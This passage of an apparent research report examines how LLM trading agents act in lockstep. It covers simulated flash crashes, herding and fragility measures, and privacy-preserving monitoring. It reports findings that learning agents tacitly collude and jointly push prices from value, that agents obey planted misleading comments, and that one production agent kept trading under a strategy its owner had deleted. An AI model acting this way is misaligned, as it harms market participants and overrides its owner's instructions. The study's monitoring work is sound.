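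6. **Look for the worst wording, and repeat the test after every update.** For each scenario, find the version that produces the most one-sided orders, since the agents' owners will not control how the news is written. A provider can also change a model for all of its users on the same day, which would make the earlier results out of date for every agent that runs on it.

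## When alike decisions become dangerous

A test before deployment measures how alike agents' decisions are, but not how much harm those decisions would do. Researchers have studied the harm mainly in simulated markets, where they know the true value of the asset and can change one condition at a time. Two such studies, by Ross and colleagues and by Wang and Saxena, suggest four conditions that make lockstep dangerous: the agents share an error, they trade large amounts relative to the market's depth, their orders arrive within a short time, and they react to price changes they caused. The first three can cause a crash without the fourth, but the fourth makes a crash deeper.

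### A shared error

Ross and colleagues first tested whether models trade alike for reasons other than correcting a wrong price. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between the price and the true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five answers per scenario and fitted a straight line that predicts the model's order from the gap alone. The residual is the part of the order that the line does not predict. If a model normally buys 1.2 shares for each dollar that a stock is underpriced, the line predicts 24 shares for a $20 gap, and an order for 30 has a residual of 6.

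The residuals were correlated, more strongly between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The variance of the residuals was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for a group, however large, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Even a very large group of such models would therefore vary about as much as a group of two independent ones.

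The link with capability is less certain than the correlation itself. Seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could strongly affect the result. Averaging five answers removes some of the randomness in each model's decisions, so individual orders would probably be less alike than the averages. Residuals also include sensible reactions to trends or analysts' views, so they are not always mistakes.

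To find out when similar decisions do harm, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one stock. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and dropped to $90 after two thirds. Each run combined agents built on one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Gemini model) with traders who bought and sold at random. The agents saw a noisy estimate of the true value. As agents replaced the random traders, the average gap between the price and the true value shrank steadily for all three models. With no random traders left, it was $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. Gemini's was the smallest because its agents placed the largest orders for a given gap.

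Ross and colleagues then added eight market comments to what every agent read in every round. When the comments were mixed, every order the agents placed still moved the price towards the true value. When all eight claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high, the pricing error rose with the share of agents in the market. When all the traders were agents, it reached five to seven times the error of the random traders. The share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Sonnet is the most capable of the three, so this fits the idea that more capable models can make a market riskier, but three models are too few to establish it.

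The misleading comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure. An agent that obeyed would have valued a $120 stock at less than $100, so the size of the error depends heavily on how Ross and colleagues wrote the comments. They ran each setup only three times and did not vary the number of agents. The reversal is more convincing than its size, because the same models in the same market went from correcting prices to distorting them when their shared input changed.

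Using several models might not prevent this. Ross and colleagues divide the variance of the residual into a part shared by agents on the same model (a), a part shared by all agents (p) and a part unique to each agent (u):

Correlation on the same model = (a + p) / (a + p + u)

Correlation on different models = p / (a + p + u)

If a is 0.3, p is 0.2 and u is 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 for agents on the same model and 0.2 for agents on different ones. If every model then treats the same false story as true, and this raises p to 2, the correlations rise to 0.82 and 0.71. Agents on different models are then almost as strongly correlated as agents on the same model.

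### Size, depth and timing

Wang and Saxena examined how many agents it takes to crash a market. They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model saw 108 market situations three times, always holding 300 shares of a large company. Half the situations included an unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all their shares in one order.

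These decisions then guided agents in a simulated market for a stock worth $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, at its own point in the cycle. "Value traders" buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Wang and Saxena call any price fall of at least 5% a flash crash.

The rate of 80 makes their results easy to check. Steady selling lowers the price until the value traders buy as fast as the others sell, so:

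Fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 shares a second, should lower the price by $2.50. In the simulation, it fell by 2.6%. Selling 220,000 shares over five minutes should lower the price by $9.17, and in the simulation it fell by 9.2%. The second sale is less than twice as large as the first but lowers the price more than three times as much because it is also faster.

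The next table applies the formula to DeepSeek agents after the false headline, which reaches 14 out of 15 of them on average.

| Agents | Shares they hold | Fall predicted from steady selling | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 1.5% | 2% |
| 150 | 45,000 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 200 | 60,000 | 2.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 90,000 | 4.4% | 100% |

All four populations hold fewer shares than the 120,000 that the market absorbed with a 2.6% fall. They cause larger falls partly because they sell within one 240-second decision cycle instead of over ten minutes. But even at that speed, steady selling would not lower the price by 5% in any row.

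The rest of the fall comes mainly from each agent selling its whole position in one order. An order for 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one, because volatility makes the simulated price more sensitive to orders. If several such orders arrive within a few seconds, the price drops sharply before the value traders can buy enough to stop it. When each agent split its sale into two equal orders, 200 agents crashed the market in only 13–17% of runs, and with four orders they never did. However, 400 agents crashed it every time, even with split orders.

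A monitor that only added up the agents' holdings would underestimate the danger. It would also need to estimate how much the agents could sell within one decision cycle, and in how many orders.

Models do not react to every false story in the same way. Wang and Saxena also showed them the false Associated Press tweet of 2013. DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases and Gemini in 96%, but Luna almost always held, usually because the tweet was unconfirmed. In the simulation, 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents reacting to the tweet crashed the market in every run, while Luna agents had no effect.

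Gemini sold in 96% of cases when the test left out President Obama's name. With the name included, it sold in only 28% and usually recognised the hoax. Testing models on famous past events can therefore make them look more careful than they would be with a new story.

### Reacting to their own price effect

Luna never traded in situations without a headline, so a falling price did not make its agents sell. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and its position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but it sometimes sold if it was already losing money. When many agents decide as DeepSeek does, each sale lowers the price and gives the others a reason to sell.

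Wang and Saxena measured this effect by adding DeepSeek agents to the 220,000-share sale, which lowers the price by 9.2% without them. The fall grew to 13.8% with 200 agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. A simple formula describes the feedback. Suppose that each 1% fall makes the agents sell enough to lower the price by another r%. That further fall causes more selling, which lowers the price by r² %, and so on:

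Total fall = initial fall / (1 − r)

An increase from 9.2% to 17.3% corresponds to an r of about 0.47, and the 23.7% fall corresponds to an r of 0.61. If r reached 1, the selling would continue until the agents ran out of shares. The formula is only a rough summary because each agent can sell its shares only once and r changes as the price falls.

The price fell further when the agents decided more often. It fell by 35.9% when 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, because more of them sold while it was still falling. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the feedback also turned a sale that lowers the price by 2.6% on its own into a crash in 94% of runs.

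Even agents that try to correct prices can overshoot. Let δ be the constant that sets how sensitive the price is to orders in Ross and colleagues' market. If agents buy λ shares for each dollar of underpricing, their orders change the gap between price and value as follows:

New gap = (1 − δλ) × old gap

Haiku's λ was about 1.25. With δ at $0.40, its agents would halve the gap each round. With δ at $1.60, they would overshoot by the full amount, so a stock that was $10 too cheap would become $10 too expensive and then $10 too cheap again. In an even thinner market, the swings would grow until the agents ran out of cash or shares. Ross and colleagues report that adding agents increased peak instability even while it reduced the average pricing error.

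Wang and Saxena also changed their simulation's settings one at a time. The table shows the results for DeepSeek's decisions. The last two columns refer to the 220,000-share sale.

| Change | Crashes after headline, 200 agents | Fall without agents | Fall with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 9.2% | 14.1% |
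| Three models mixed | 92% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Sensitivity to orders does not rise | 0% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Cycles vary from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 9.2% | 13.3% |

Mixing the three models barely helped after the headline, because all three usually sold on it. It helped more in the large sale, because a third of the agents followed Luna and did not sell when the price fell. Mixing models therefore helps only if they react differently to the event.

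Having agents act for different types of investor also had a mixed effect. Buy-and-hold and value investors mostly ignored the headline, but trend followers sold when prices fell. As a result, even Luna's agents now deepened the large fall, from 9.2% to 12.7%.

Most of these changes raised the number of agents needed for a crash but did not prevent one. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run under every change in the table except the last, which reduced crashes to 13% of runs. With 600 agents on varied cycles, 97% of runs crashed.

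### Agents that learn by trial and error

The agents in both simulations ran on language models, but many trading programs learn from their own results. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of agent in a simulated investment fund that can fail if too many investors withdraw. The investors that used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past results, all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough to survive everyone leaving. Each failure during training had lowered the value they assigned to staying, while withdrawing brought a small but certain payment.

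Agents that share a model do not always act in lockstep. Investors run by identical language models never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund's survival depended on what the others did, some withdrew and others stayed, because the same model sometimes predicted that the others would stay and sometimes that they would leave. Giving each investor private, imprecise information about the fund made them act more alike, because it helped them choose between the two predictions.

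Learning agents can also coordinate in ways that make order flow look more balanced. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated informed traders in an extended version of Kyle's model. The traders used Q-learning and did not communicate, but they learned to place smaller orders than competition would normally produce, which kept more of their information out of the price and raised their profits. In some markets, they all traded aggressively after an unusual price move, which made it costly for any of them to deviate from the smaller orders. In noisier markets, they abandoned large orders after unlucky losses and never learned that such orders were worthwhile. They all used the same algorithm and settings, which made coordination easier, although Dou and colleagues say this was not strictly necessary. Smaller informed orders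 would tend to lower VPIN, so VPIN could fall as coordination became stronger.

*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects that there can be no collusion without an agreement. That is a reasonable objection to the word, but the loss of competition would be the same whatever it is called. A follow-up to the Wharton paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), describes learning agents that plan ahead. When other investors strongly followed price trends, these agents learned to push prices away from true value together and then close their positions at a profit. Their orders would probably be one-sided, first in one direction and then in the other.

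### How far the simulations apply to real markets

Wang and Saxena compare their simulated market to a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. They note that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but a crash of this kind is much less likely today than the 1% suggests. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the stock, whereas Robinhood's accounts hold less than $2,000 on average. The 1,500 agents would therefore own $45 million of a single stock, or about 18% of all the money in those accounts. Real customers also own different stocks, and some have to approve each trade. Such a crash will become easier to cause if agents manage more money.

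In other ways, the simulations may understate the danger. Wang and Saxena's value traders know the true value, never run out of money and never leave, unlike the real buyers of May 2010. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026) simulated a market without language models and found that when nearly all traders strongly imitated one another, the order book had no buyers or no sellers at about 34% of events.

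Some of the numbers are also imprecise. Wang and Saxena's market used only nine answers from each model for each combination of price change, headline and profit or loss. When they resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. The crashes after the headline are more reliable, since two of the models sold every time they were shown it. When Luna instead made each decision live during the ten minutes after the headline, responding to prices its own agents had moved, the market still crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400.

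Both simulations contain only one stock. In a model with many stocks, Kohli finds that shared views mostly move money from one stock to another, while automatic risk controls that act together cause market-wide selling. Real portfolios also differ more than those of Ross and colleagues' agents, which all began with the same cash and shares. The agents therefore reached their limits at similar times, and this was the main reason different models behaved alike in their market.

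A crash among AI agents also doesn't prove that they acted in lockstep. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) replayed simulations with some of the agents' actions replaced by safe ones, to see which actions had caused an extreme event. In their simulated stock market, a few agents with short-term strategies drove the extreme price swings.

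Similarity between agents may also be hard to see before markets come under stress. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, argue that agents can make different forecasts in calm markets and still agree under stress, because they interpret the market in the same way. Suppose two agents both use the price trend and volatility, but one gives more weight to the trend. They will often disagree on an ordinary day. If prices fall and volatility jumps, both signals favor selling, so the agents will agree despite their different weights. Qiu and Han present the effect on markets only as a hypothesis.

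*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the research, found no study that applied a market-level measure of herding to live trading by agents. Its experimental evidence is mixed. It contrasts Hansen and Lee's result with a study in which language models copied analysts' ratings. Large institutions may not supply data on live trading by agents soon, since the professional traders interviewed in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while.

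The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is building a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to compare fund managers that run on language models with managers that follow fixed rules. They plan to study what makes the agents' decisions correlated and whether stress strengthens the correlation (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). BIS still listed the project as ongoing in June 2026.

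## How to build a lockstep measure from agents' orders

VPIN can give the same reading for a thousand agents in lockstep as for a thousand independent agents and one large seller. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy or sell one share in every volume bucket. The unsigned imbalance averages about 0.025 if they decide independently, and about 0.25 if the actions of every pair of agents have a correlation of 0.1.

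Now suppose the agents are independent again, but an outside investor also sells 333 shares in every bucket. Each bucket holds 1,333 shares, and the agents' trades mostly cancel out, so the imbalance is about 333/1,333, or 0.25. VPIN is therefore the same in both cases, although a regulator would need to respond to them very differently.

Keeping the sign of the imbalance helps only a little. The outside investor always sells, while the correlated agents may buy in one bucket and sell in the next, so their signed imbalance averages to zero over many buckets. But within one bucket, or if the agents keep selling for an hour, the signed imbalance is the same in both cases. Telling the two cases apart requires records of who sent the orders.

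### Labelling the orders

Brokers are in the best position to supply these records. Robinhood's agents trade from dedicated accounts, and customers who use the built-in agent choose a named model, as Roberts reported. The company could therefore match those orders to models. It may know much less about agents that customers connect from outside. When it opened its platform to them in May, Robinhood (2026) said its support team can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did, but that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents.

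Exchanges can require every broker to label orders. In India, rules on algorithmic trading by private investors have applied to all stockbrokers since 1 April 2026, under a circular from the market regulator, SEBI (2025). The National Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) classifies every order that a customer's program sends directly to a broker as algorithmic, and these orders must carry a tag. Customers who send no more than ten orders a second can use a standardised tag. This would help to separate automated orders from manual ones, but orders from agents on GPT and agents on Claude could carry the same tag.

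Audit trails, the records regulators use to reconstruct trading, have a similar gap because they show what an agent ordered but not why, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. The survey also notes that companies update the models they host, so the model a firm tested may not be the one that later places the orders. A label should therefore give the exact model version the agent used to make its decision.

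Even the exact model version is not enough, because agents can also act alike when they share the same surrounding software. The best evidence comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a study of two groups of agents on platforms run by the researchers' own company. One group, which traded cryptocurrency derivatives mostly with simulated money, saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. Agents were 1.75 times as likely to choose an asset just inside the list as one just outside it. Two agents on different models could easily buy the same asset because they see the same list.

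An agent may also not be following its owner's current instructions. One agent in that group opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and it still cited the deleted text three weeks later.

A useful record would therefore contain:

- the time, asset, side and size of each order, including orders that the agent later cancelled;
- a code for the agent and another for its owner, since one person may run many agents;
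- the model version, prompt template, tools and data feeds at the time of the decision;
- a decision number, so that 100 small orders from one decision count once;
- decisions not to trade.

### Choosing a clock

The next choice is how to divide trading into windows. Volume buckets work poorly for measuring similarity because other traders can fill them. If fast traders suddenly exchange ten times as many shares, each bucket contains a tenth as many agents, and chance affects the result more.

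One alternative is to close each window after a fixed number of agents' decisions, including decisions to hold. If 1,000 agents each decide every five minutes, a window of 1,000 decisions lasts five minutes and includes about one decision from each agent. Chance affects every window about equally because each has the same number of decisions. When falling prices make some agents decide more often, the monitor should count each agent once per window, or the most active agents will dominate the measure.

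Windows that are too short split up agents reacting to the same event. Wang and Saxena's simulated agents each decided once every 240 seconds, so a one-minute window would contain only a quarter of their reactions to a headline. In the other group that Barton and colleagues studied, about 3,500 accounts, or "vaults", all run by the same Qwen model, traded real money in 12 cryptocurrency tokens for three weeks in early 2026. On 1 March, 1,544 vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour, but the busiest minute had only 441 purchases.

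After a known event, such as a company announcement, the window can start at the event. In some of their tests, Li and Bandyopadhyay combined the announcement round with the two rounds after it. This makes a reaction easier to detect because it excludes unrelated trading, but whoever is monitoring must first know that the event happened.

Clock time is better for measuring the pressure that agents put on the market, because that pressure depends on the net number of shares per minute.

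### Counting shares and agents

Within each window, subtract each agent's sales from its purchases to get its net trade. This removes agents that buy and immediately resell. The agents' imbalance can then be calculated in two ways:

Imbalance by shares = sum of net trades / sum of their sizes, ignoring signs

Imbalance by agents = (net buyers − net sellers) / (net buyers + net sellers)

The imbalance by shares and the imbalance by agents can differ greatly. If nine agents buy 100 shares each and one sells 900, most of the agents made the same decision, so the imbalance by agents is 0.8 towards buying. But the imbalance by shares is 0, so together they put no net pressure on the price. If five agents buy 100 shares each, four sell 100 each and one sells 900, the agents are evenly split and the imbalance by agents is 0. Their orders still put net selling pressure on the price, because the imbalance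 by shares is 0.44 towards selling.

Trades between agents are also a problem because each one adds a purchase and an equal sale. If agents did all the trading in a market, their imbalance by shares would always be zero. The imbalance by agents would still show 900 small sellers facing one large buyer. Counting submitted orders as well as completed trades would also show sellers who failed to find a buyer.

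Calculating net orders separately for each model also helps. When Li and Bandyopadhyay reworded the share-issue announcement, net orders shifted towards selling by 68 among Qwen agents, and towards buying by 28 among Mistral agents and 37 among Llama agents, so the total changed by only 3. To measure such cancelling, they divide the size of the change in the total by the sum of the sizes of the models' separate changes, which here gives 3/133, or 2%. For the announcement about job cuts, the result was 96%, because nearly all of the change was in the same direction.

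### The herding measure

An imbalance by agents still needs a comparison, because small groups often agree by chance. The usual solution in finance is a herding measure named after the economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) gives the formula:

Herding = |B/N − p| − A

N is the number of trades or traders, B is the number of buys or buyers, and p is the expected value of B/N. A is the average distance between B/N and p that would arise by chance if everyone decided independently.

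If 80 of 100 agents buy and the expected share is half, the distance between the actual and expected shares is 0.30. Chance alone would produce an average distance of 0.04, so the measure is 0.26. If 8 of 10 agents buy, the distance is also 0.30, but chance alone would produce an average distance of 0.12, so the measure falls to 0.18.

Subtracting A makes the measure average zero for independent agents, whatever their number, but a single reading from a small group is still unreliable. If only two agents trade and both buy, the measure is 0.25, almost the same as when 80 of 100 agents buy. Two independent agents would take the same side half the time, but 80 or more of 100 independent agents would almost never all buy by chance. A monitor should also report how often chance would produce each reading.

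The choice of p matters most in a crash. The standard method calculates p from all trades in all stocks during the same period. Suppose that 90% of agents' trades in every stock are sales. Then p is 0.1, the share of buyers in each stock is also 0.1, and the measure is about zero although nearly everyone is selling. This version can detect agents crowding into or out of particular stocks, but not agents selling everything. A measure meant to detect both should use a p calculated from earlier, ordinary days.

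The measure also barely reflects how many agents trade. With an expected share of half, 25 buyers and no sellers give 0.42, while 1,544 buyers and no sellers give 0.49. Yet the FEET episode is remarkable because of the gap between 25 and 1,544. The Qwen vaults made about 300,000 transactions in three weeks, or roughly 600 an hour. If half were purchases, spread evenly over the 12 tokens, each token would have had about 25 purchases an hour. FEET had at least 60 times as many.

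A fixed count of traders can't replace such a comparison. Barton and colleagues counted a "sell cascade" whenever at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes, and found 3,878 of them, or about 185 a day. Because the vaults averaged about 100 transactions every ten minutes, some of these cascades probably arose by chance.

They also report that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both purchases and sales. That is weak evidence that buying and selling were balanced, since a period with 441 purchases and one sale would count.

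### The effective number from sums

The herding measure describes one window at a time, while the effective number of agents describes how alike the agents usually are. Kohli shows that the effective number can be calculated from one sum per window, without comparing every pair of agents.

For each agent, subtract its usual net trade from its net trade in the window, and divide the result by its usual standard deviation. Add up these standardised trades for all N agents and call the total S. If the average correlation between agents is ρ, then the average value of S² is N + N(N−1)ρ. Dividing N² by this gives N / (1 + (N−1)ρ), which is the formula for the effective number:

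Effective number = N² / average of S²

In the example of 1,000 agents trading one share each, the average of S² is 1,000 if they are independent and 100,900 if their correlation is 0.1. The effective numbers are 1,000 and 9.9, respectively. The table shows long-run averages for the three cases at the start of this section, with the herding measure and the effective number calculated only from the agents' orders.

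| Case | VPIN | Herding measure | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 0.025 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Agents with a correlation of 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 9.9 |
| Independent agents and one outside seller | 0.25 | 0 | 1,000 |

Both of the new statistics separate the agents in lockstep from the outside seller, which VPIN cannot do.

More windows make the estimate more precise. If S is normally distributed and the windows are independent, the relative error for T windows is about √(2/T). With 50 windows, the error is about 20%, which is easily small enough to distinguish 9.9 from 1,000.

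Rare lockstep is much harder to detect this way. Suppose that agents decide independently in 99% of windows and all do the same thing in the remaining 1%. Their average correlation is 0.01, but a sample of 50 windows has a 61% chance of containing no such episode, in which case the agents would look independent. When an episode does occur, the herding measure shows it immediately, while the effective number averages it over the whole sample.

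A monitor has to subtract each agent's usual trade and track any constant leaning separately. Otherwise the formula counts that leaning as correlation. If 1,000 independent agents each buy 60% of the time, the average of S² is about 41,000 and the effective number appears to be 24.

### Removing what volume and volatility explain

A new herding measure might be an indirect measure of how busy the market is, as Andersen and Bondarenko found for VPIN. An analyst can check for this by recording the measure in many past windows, along with the number of active agents, the hour, and the volume and volatility just before each window. The analyst can then use a regression to predict the measure from these conditions and subtract the prediction from each new reading. If the measure is normally 0.08 after a volatile hour and 0.03 after a quiet one, a reading of 0.10 is 0.02 above normal in the first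 case and 0.07 in the second.

The volume and volatility must come from before the window, because agents in lockstep can cause heavy trading and large price movements. Adjusting for conditions during the window would remove part of the lockstep that the monitor is supposed to detect.

Even earlier volatility can cause lockstep. If a thousand agents follow the same rule to sell when volatility rises, the regression will treat their selling as normal for a volatile market, and the adjusted measure may stay near zero. A monitor should therefore keep both the adjusted measure, which shows whether the statistic adds information beyond volume and volatility, and the raw one, which shows how one-sided the agents' decisions are, even when volatility is the reason.

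### Pooling sums without revealing clients

No broker sees all agents, and brokers cannot publish their clients' trades. Because the effective number needs only the total S, Kohli proposes that each firm standardise its clients' trades, cap each client's contribution, and add them up. The firms would then combine their totals through secure aggregation, which reveals the overall sum but not each firm's part.

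In a simple version, each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts. Suppose that three brokers have totals of 120, −40 and 75:

| Broker | True total | Shared with A | Shared with B | Shared with C | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | – | +500 | +200 | 820 |
| B | −40 | −500 | – | +300 | −240 |
| C | 75 | −200 | −300 | – | −425 |
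| Sum | 155 | | | | 155 |

The reported figures reveal nothing useful about any one broker, but they add up to the correct total because the secret numbers cancel out.

The exact sum could still give away information about one client, for example if somebody knew everyone else's trades. Kohli therefore adds random noise to each published sum, a technique called differential privacy. It makes the result almost equally likely whether or not any particular client is included. Since the variance of the noise is public, the supervisor can correct for it:

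Effective number = N² / (average of published S² − variance of noise)

For the 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 50 would raise the average of S² from 100,900 to 103,400, and subtracting 2,500 restores the correct value. The method works best when agents act in lockstep, because the noise then makes the estimate's relative error only 2% larger. For independent agents, the noise would raise the average from 1,000 to 3,500 and make the relative error three and a half times as large.

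The noise also matters less as the number of clients grows. In Kohli's simulations with 100,000 clients, the strictest privacy setting changed the estimate by a median of only 0.2%. The number of days limits accuracy more than the noise does. Even without noise, 1,260 daily sums (five years of trading) give a relative error of about 4%.

Firms can pool the other statistics in the same way, sharing the numbers of buyers and sellers for the herding measure and the total in dollars for net pressure. The dollar total is essential because standardising gives a client who trades $100 the same weight as one who trades $1 million.

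Offsetting trades like those of the hedge funds in August 2007 would cancel out in a single total for the whole market. Supervisors would need separate sums for each stock and each model, and would have to add more noise to each sum to give the same privacy. Kohli's analysis also assumes that firms carry out the protocol correctly. Secure aggregation hides each firm's contribution, so a false total would be hard to notice, and supervisors would have to audit firms' records as well.

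### Kohli's fragility index

Kohli built an index to show how much the market would fall, which none of these statistics does, and tested it in a simulated market of 20 large American stocks. In the standard version, agents trade daily for clients and own 5% of the market. They partly share their views of each stock. Half of them reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% have a rule that halves a client's holdings after a 15% loss.

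The index estimates how easily the agents' combined trading could push down the whole market:

Fragility index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √F / (1 − κ)

F is the standard deviation of the agents' daily net trading, as a fraction of normal daily volume. σ is the volatility of the market's daily returns, and Y is a constant for how strongly orders move prices. The square root reflects evidence from real markets that an order four times as large moves the price only about twice as far.

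The feedback term, κ, is the effect of agents' trades on prices times the effect of prices on agents' trades the next day. If selling 1% of daily volume lowers the market by 0.2%, and a 1% fall makes agents sell 0.5% of daily volume the next day, κ is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.

If Y is 1, σ is 1.2% and F is 4%, the index is 10,000 × 0.012 × 0.2 / 0.9, or about 27. It doubles if F rises to 16%. A regression on the simulated markets converts the index into an expected fall, and doubling the index roughly doubles that fall.

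Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated five-year economies with randomly chosen features, such as the agents' share of the market, which ranged from 0.5% to 15%. He calculated the index from the first half of each simulation and used it to predict the size of the worst falls in the second half, defined as the fall that the agents' own trading exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods. He fitted the relationship on 160 economies and tested it on the other 80. The table shows out-of-sample R², the share of the variation that each measure predicted. Zero means the measure did no better than guessing the average.

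| Measure | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without feedback | 0.56 |
| Volatility of agents' total flow (F) | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Correlation of agents' views | 0.12 |
| Correlation of agents' flows | 0.01 |
| Concentration of model providers | −0.01 |

The index was clearly the best measure in the table. Its average error was 0.39 percentage points, still large compared with a median fall of 0.87%. The feedback term added nothing, because the square-root rule kept feedback weak in these economies.

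The test favours the index because the simulated prices follow the same square-root rule as the index, with a Y that varied from 0.5 to 1.5 between economies. Real markets may follow a different rule, and estimates of Y would be less certain. The test also does not compare the index with market volatility alone or with the size of earlier falls, so it is unclear how much the agents' flow adds to a forecast based on volatility. This was also the main problem with the evidence for VPIN.

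The index would also be too slow to provide a warning during a crash. Kohli calculated it from two and a half years of daily data, so it estimates how badly a market could react to its agents' trading rather than whether those agents are acting in lockstep today.

### Why likeness predicted so little

The correlation of agents' flows predicted almost nothing in Kohli's test, even though the effective number is calculated from it. One reason is that the correlation doesn't account for the agents' size. In Kohli's approximation, the agents' total flow is proportional to their market share times the square root of the correlation. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 doubles the flow, while raising the market share from 0.5% to 15% multiplies it by 30.

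The other reason is that shared views mostly moved money between stocks. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold $10,000, split equally between two stocks, and all come to prefer the first. If each moves $1,000 from the second to the first, the agents are in perfect lockstep, but their total purchases equal their total sales. The first stock rises, the second falls, and the market as a whole hardly moves.

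Synchronized risk rules can instead make all agents sell both stocks at once. Suppose each agent aims for a volatility of 10% and holds shares in proportion to that target divided by measured volatility. If measured volatility rises from 10% to 20%, every agent sells half its holding of each stock. Together they sell $5 million of shares and buy nothing. Agents with opposite views of the two stocks would do the same, because they all react to the same volatility.

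Shared views made market-wide falls slightly smaller in some of Kohli's simulations. When agents held strong views, the worst falls were 2.05% with independent views and 1.44% when every agent used the same provider. This follows from the square-root rule for price impact. One more unit of selling raises the square root from 3 to 3.16 if a stock already has an imbalance of 9 units, but from 0 to 1 if it has none. Shared views leave large imbalances in individual stocks, so sales triggered by the risk rules add less to the fall. When Kohli made price impact proportional to order size, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

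The result depends heavily on whether agents are comparing stocks or judging the whole market. In the standard simulation, they mostly judge stocks relative to each other. Kohli also simulated a false pessimistic signal about the whole market. When the signal reached agents on every provider, prices fell by about 1.2%, whether one provider dominated or ten had equal shares. When it reached agents on only one provider, prices fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents and by 0.19% if it served 10%. Similarity between agents therefore mattered when they shared a mistake about the whole market.

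Language-model agents may make such mistakes more often than Kohli's simulated agents, which follow fixed rules. Wang and Saxena's models usually sold all their shares after one false headline, and a similar headline about the whole economy might make them sell every stock they hold. The two simulations support different conclusions about similarity among agents largely because only Kohli's lets agents switch between stocks.

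Kohli's other assumptions also limit the result. Nobody knows what share of real agents follow volatility rules or how similar their settings are. The simulation has no bonds or thinly traded shares, and other investors appear only through the price rule, so they cannot withdraw or step in to buy. It runs in daily steps, so it cannot show a crash that lasts minutes. Its smallest share for the agents, 0.5%, is far above the present level. Robinhood's $250 million would be 0.5% of a market worth $50 billion, but American shares are worth tens of trillions.

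### Which statistic answers which question

| Question | Statistic | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are agents deciding alike now? | Herding measure, with the share of agents that trade | Numbers of buyers, sellers and inactive agents | Ignores the size of trades |
| How alike are they usually? | Effective number | Standardised sums over many windows | Can miss rare lockstep |
| How hard are they pushing the price? | Signed net flow per minute, compared with normal volume and waiting orders | Order sizes and the order book | Does not separate one large agent from many small ones |
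| How far could their trading lower the market? | Fragility index | Long record of agents' total flow, returns and price impact | Tested only in simulation, and too slow for an alarm |

An alarm for dangerous lockstep should require high readings of both likeness and net pressure, with a lower pressure threshold in markets that are more vulnerable according to the fragility index. If the alarm used only likeness, it would go off when 900 agents each bought one share of a heavily traded stock. A single large seller could set it off if it used only pressure.

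Where orders carry no labels, a monitor can measure only the net pressure from all traders together.

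## How to tell imitation from shared causes

Suppose an alarm goes off because most agents are selling the same stock. They may run on the same model, use the same tool or risk rule, or have read the same headline. Each of these is a common input, which makes agents act alike without any contact. The agents may also be imitating one another.

The remedy depends on why the agents act alike. A public correction can stop agents that are reacting to a false story, but not agents that are following a rule to sell when volatility rises. Somebody would have to change that rule. If a shared model is the cause, its provider has to fix it or the agents' owners have to switch to another. Blocking messages between agents helps only if they were imitating one another.

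### The reflection problem

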